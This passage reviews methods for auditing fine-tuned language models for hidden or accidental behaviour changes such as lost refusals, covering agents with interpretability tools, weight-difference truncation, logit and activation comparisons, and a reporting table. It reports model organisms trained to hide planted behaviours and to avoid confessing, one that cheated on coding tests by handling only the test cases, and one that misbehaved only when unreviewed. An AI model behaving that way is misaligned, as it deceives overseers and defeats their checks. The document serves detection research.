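Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models. They lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points after the stronger training against confessing.

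An SAE did help to uncover one model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the SAE, and in 15 when it supplied the first words of the model's answers. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so an auditor may get worse results on a new model.

An agent may fail to use the right evidence even when its tool finds it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE found latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A miss rate therefore describes the performance of the whole audit, including whoever interprets the results, and should be measured again if the auditor's language model changes.

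Unlike an audit of "no change", AuditBench gave the agent no base model for comparison, which made the task harder. But the agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates include no penalty for false alarms.

### Keeping one direction of the weight change

An auditor with access to the base model can run a simple test on the same models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes rank-one truncation, which keeps only the SVD component with the largest singular value from each weight difference ΔW and adds it to the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also uses strong directions, but it is applied to the successor model without altering it.

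Researchers hoped that the strongest piece would carry the planted behaviour and the weaker ones would carry the training not to admit it. They asked the truncated models 15 general questions about their unusual habits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. The guesses succeeded for 85 to 98% of models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% of those trained on transcripts. These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because a different model made the guesses.

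The gap may exist because transcript-trained models rarely admitted their behaviour even before any training against confessing. They did so 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. Removing the later training cannot make a model describe a habit that it never learned to describe. The one-piece limit also matters, because when researchers tried the method on a model with 52 planted biases, one piece revealed none of them, while two or three pieces revealed three.

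A chat model that lost some refusals during arithmetic training probably has no hidden information about the change for questioning to reveal, so the auditor should measure the truncated model's refusal rate instead of asking about its habits. Transcript-trained models are the closer comparison, so the auditor should expect a success rate closer to 18% than to 98% until a test shows otherwise.

The same paper describes a purely behavioural method, adversarial decoding, that performs equally well. It amplifies the differences between the two models' logits, which brings out words that the successor would rarely produce. It can work without the base model by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

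### Predicting side effects from latents

MNEME, from *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the audit considered here because it looks for unintended changes. The method trains a crosscoder on 200 million tokens of general text, without using the fine-tuning data, and uses latent scaling to find latents that became stronger or weaker. A language model then describes each of these latents and assigns it a subject. If many weakened latents concern chemistry, for example, the method predicts worse answers about chemistry.

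The paper reports an accuracy of up to 95% on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. On these models, the predictions matched the affected MMLU subjects with 92 to 98% accuracy, depending on which one was tested, compared with 47% for random guessing.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a claim of no change, because high accuracy is easy to reach when most exam subjects are undamaged. MNEME predicted which subjects of a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, had got worse in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Its accuracy was 92.2%, but it missed 37% of the damaged subjects (63% recall).

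Kassem and colleagues also tested whether MNEME finds latents related to harmful behaviour. It scored 68.2% on the insecure-code model and 82.2% on a model trained to obey absolutely. In both tests, precision was 100% and accuracy equalled recall. Since MNEME missed some effects, this can happen only if every case was a real effect, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The tests therefore measure how much MNEME missed, but not how often it raises false alarms.

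On a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the training topic alone. An auditor should include such a guess as a baseline, since it takes almost no effort.

### Fine-tuning the successor as a test

Kane and colleagues' limited-parameter fine-tuning can help reveal a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, even if the auditor does not know the trigger. The auditor briefly trains the suspect model on examples that show the suspected behaviour without the trigger, updating only a random 3 to 25% of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the triggered behaviour should learn to show it without the trigger faster than a model that does not have it.

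The score is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the result after training all of them. The auditor compares R with that of a control model, or with R for unrelated behaviours in the same model. With too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks on the models' answers failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. Fine-tuning only a limited share of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs, usually best when that share was 3 to 10%.

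The audit also separated seven AuditBench models from their base, Qwen3-14B, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviour. The researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly. In a test without planting, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned much more easily to claim falsely that it had run code than to lash out at users. At 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for lashing out. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger lashing out.

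The experiments took about 541 GPU-hours in total. On the small models, 993 runs took 291 hours, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, testing one behaviour in two models, at four parameter fractions with three random seeds each, would take about seven hours. This makes the method practical for a short list of behaviours. However, it needs examples of each behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established its miss or false alarm rates.

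An auditor could train both the arithmetic model and its base on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and test whether the arithmetic model learns to comply faster. A difference would be a reason to run further tests before reporting "no change". It would not prove that the arithmetic model had a hidden trigger, because its refusals might just have become easier to train away.

### Behavioural methods as the competition

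Diff Mining is one of the output comparisons that internal methods have to beat. For each possible next token v in a context x, it calculates

Δ_v(x) = logit_succ(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

One method records the tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning at each position in a sample of ordinary text, then lists those that appear most often. If a model was trained on false facts about baking, the logits of words like "cake" rise even in unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and the top 100 tokens, which keeps the computation small.

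On the model with 52 biases, Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of them, even though the model had been trained to hide them. It also beat a method based on activation differences at every tested mixture of planted and unrelated data. To check refusals, an auditor could apply the same formula to the first words of answers to harmful requests. The formula usually lists only rises, so the auditor should also look at falls.

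Kempf and colleagues tried their language-model comparison and the SAE-based method, both of which use only the models' answers, on a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The language-model comparison also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female. The assumption almost never appeared in answers to the 1,000 general prompts. Internal methods have the most to offer in cases like this, but they have to find the assumption on the same prompts, with a similar amount of computation and a similar false alarm rate.

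### Whether planted changes are too easy to find

An audit that misses few planted changes may still miss many accidental ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 test models with planted changes. It averages the activation difference over the first five tokens of unrelated web texts, then translates that average into words and uses it to steer the model's answers.

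An agent with this information and five prompts identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not this information. The paper attributes the strong trace to overfitting on training examples that all shared the same topic. Broad training in the style of a chat model left little or no trace. When half of the training data for false facts was unrelated text, the agents on average no longer identified the topic.

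A model fine-tuned only on arithmetic is also narrowly trained, so a strong trace of arithmetic in its activations is realistic. But that trace may not show any change in refusals, because none of the training examples involved them. A model deliberately trained to comply, using hundreds of harmful examples, is therefore a much easier test for the audit than one that lost its refusals by accident.

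Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours with several training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed them about equally often. One behaviour was a preference for Italian food. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers built it into the developer's original preference training.

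Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. All these models had about a billion parameters, so the rates may differ in larger ones. But the results depended on the training method, which is a problem for any audit tested on only one kind of planted model.

Planting can also make an internal method look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 published test models and found that the planted behaviour was easier to read from the activations of those that had kept more of their general ability (a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores). They recommend checking general ability as well as the planted behaviour, and merging a damaged test model partly back into its base:

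W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_planted

An auditor can also vary the size of a planted change by adjusting q. Lowering q from 1 shows roughly how small a change the audit can catch. The refusal rate may not change in proportion to q, so the auditor has to measure it at each step.

The most realistic test models may be ones whose behavior changed by accident. A colleague can fine-tune copies of the base model on many harmless data sets and measure each copy's refusal rate with far more prompts than the audit will use. Copies that refuse less often than the base model serve as changed models, and the rest serve as controls. The colleague still has to plant some triggers, because measuring outputs would not reveal a trigger that arose by accident.

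### What developers do before release

Kane and colleagues write that audits of frontier models before release typically involve prompting the model and observing its answers. They cite 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that such audits take place. Kocher and colleagues point to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compares the outputs of two models using logit diff amplification. This method exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits during sampling so that rare behaviours appear more often. It is unclear from these accounts how often developers also compare internal components before release.

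### Deciding what to report

The table below covers one behaviour, refusals, on a stated set of prompts. "Same" means the difference passed an equivalence test, and "different" means the auditor has shown a change larger than the tolerance. If the auditor can show neither, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs to test more prompts.

"Components" covers the direction and activity of the known components. "Effect" is how much the refusal margin changes when the auditor removes or patches them. The distinction matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, finding a feature only in the fine-tuned model does not show that the model uses it. A report of "no change" should also give the tolerance, as well as the measured miss rate and its interval for changes of the relevant kind and size.

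| Outputs | Components | Effect | What the auditor may say | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The audit found no change in refusals beyond the tolerance on these prompts. | Try disguised requests and likely triggers, then report the result with the miss rate. |
| Same | Same | Different | Refusals match, but the model uses the known components differently. | Find what offsets the difference, and test prompts on which it might not. |
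| Same | Different | Same | Refusals match, and the internal drift has no measured effect on them. | Compare the drift with a control's, and refit old probes before using them again. |
| Same | Different | Different | Refusals match, but the model produces them differently. | Search for the circuit again, widen the prompts, and repeat the audit after any further training or merging. |
| Different | Same | Same | Refusals changed, and the cause lies outside the known components. | Patch whole layers and the strongest difference directions to find it. |
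| Different | Same | Different | Refusals changed, and the known components now affect them differently. | Swap the weights of later layers between the models. |
| Different | Different | Same | Refusals changed, but the drift in the known components is probably not the cause. | Look for a new path, as when the components are the same. |
| Different | Different | Different | Refusals changed, and the known components are probably involved. | Patch in the base model's values and measure how many refusals return. |
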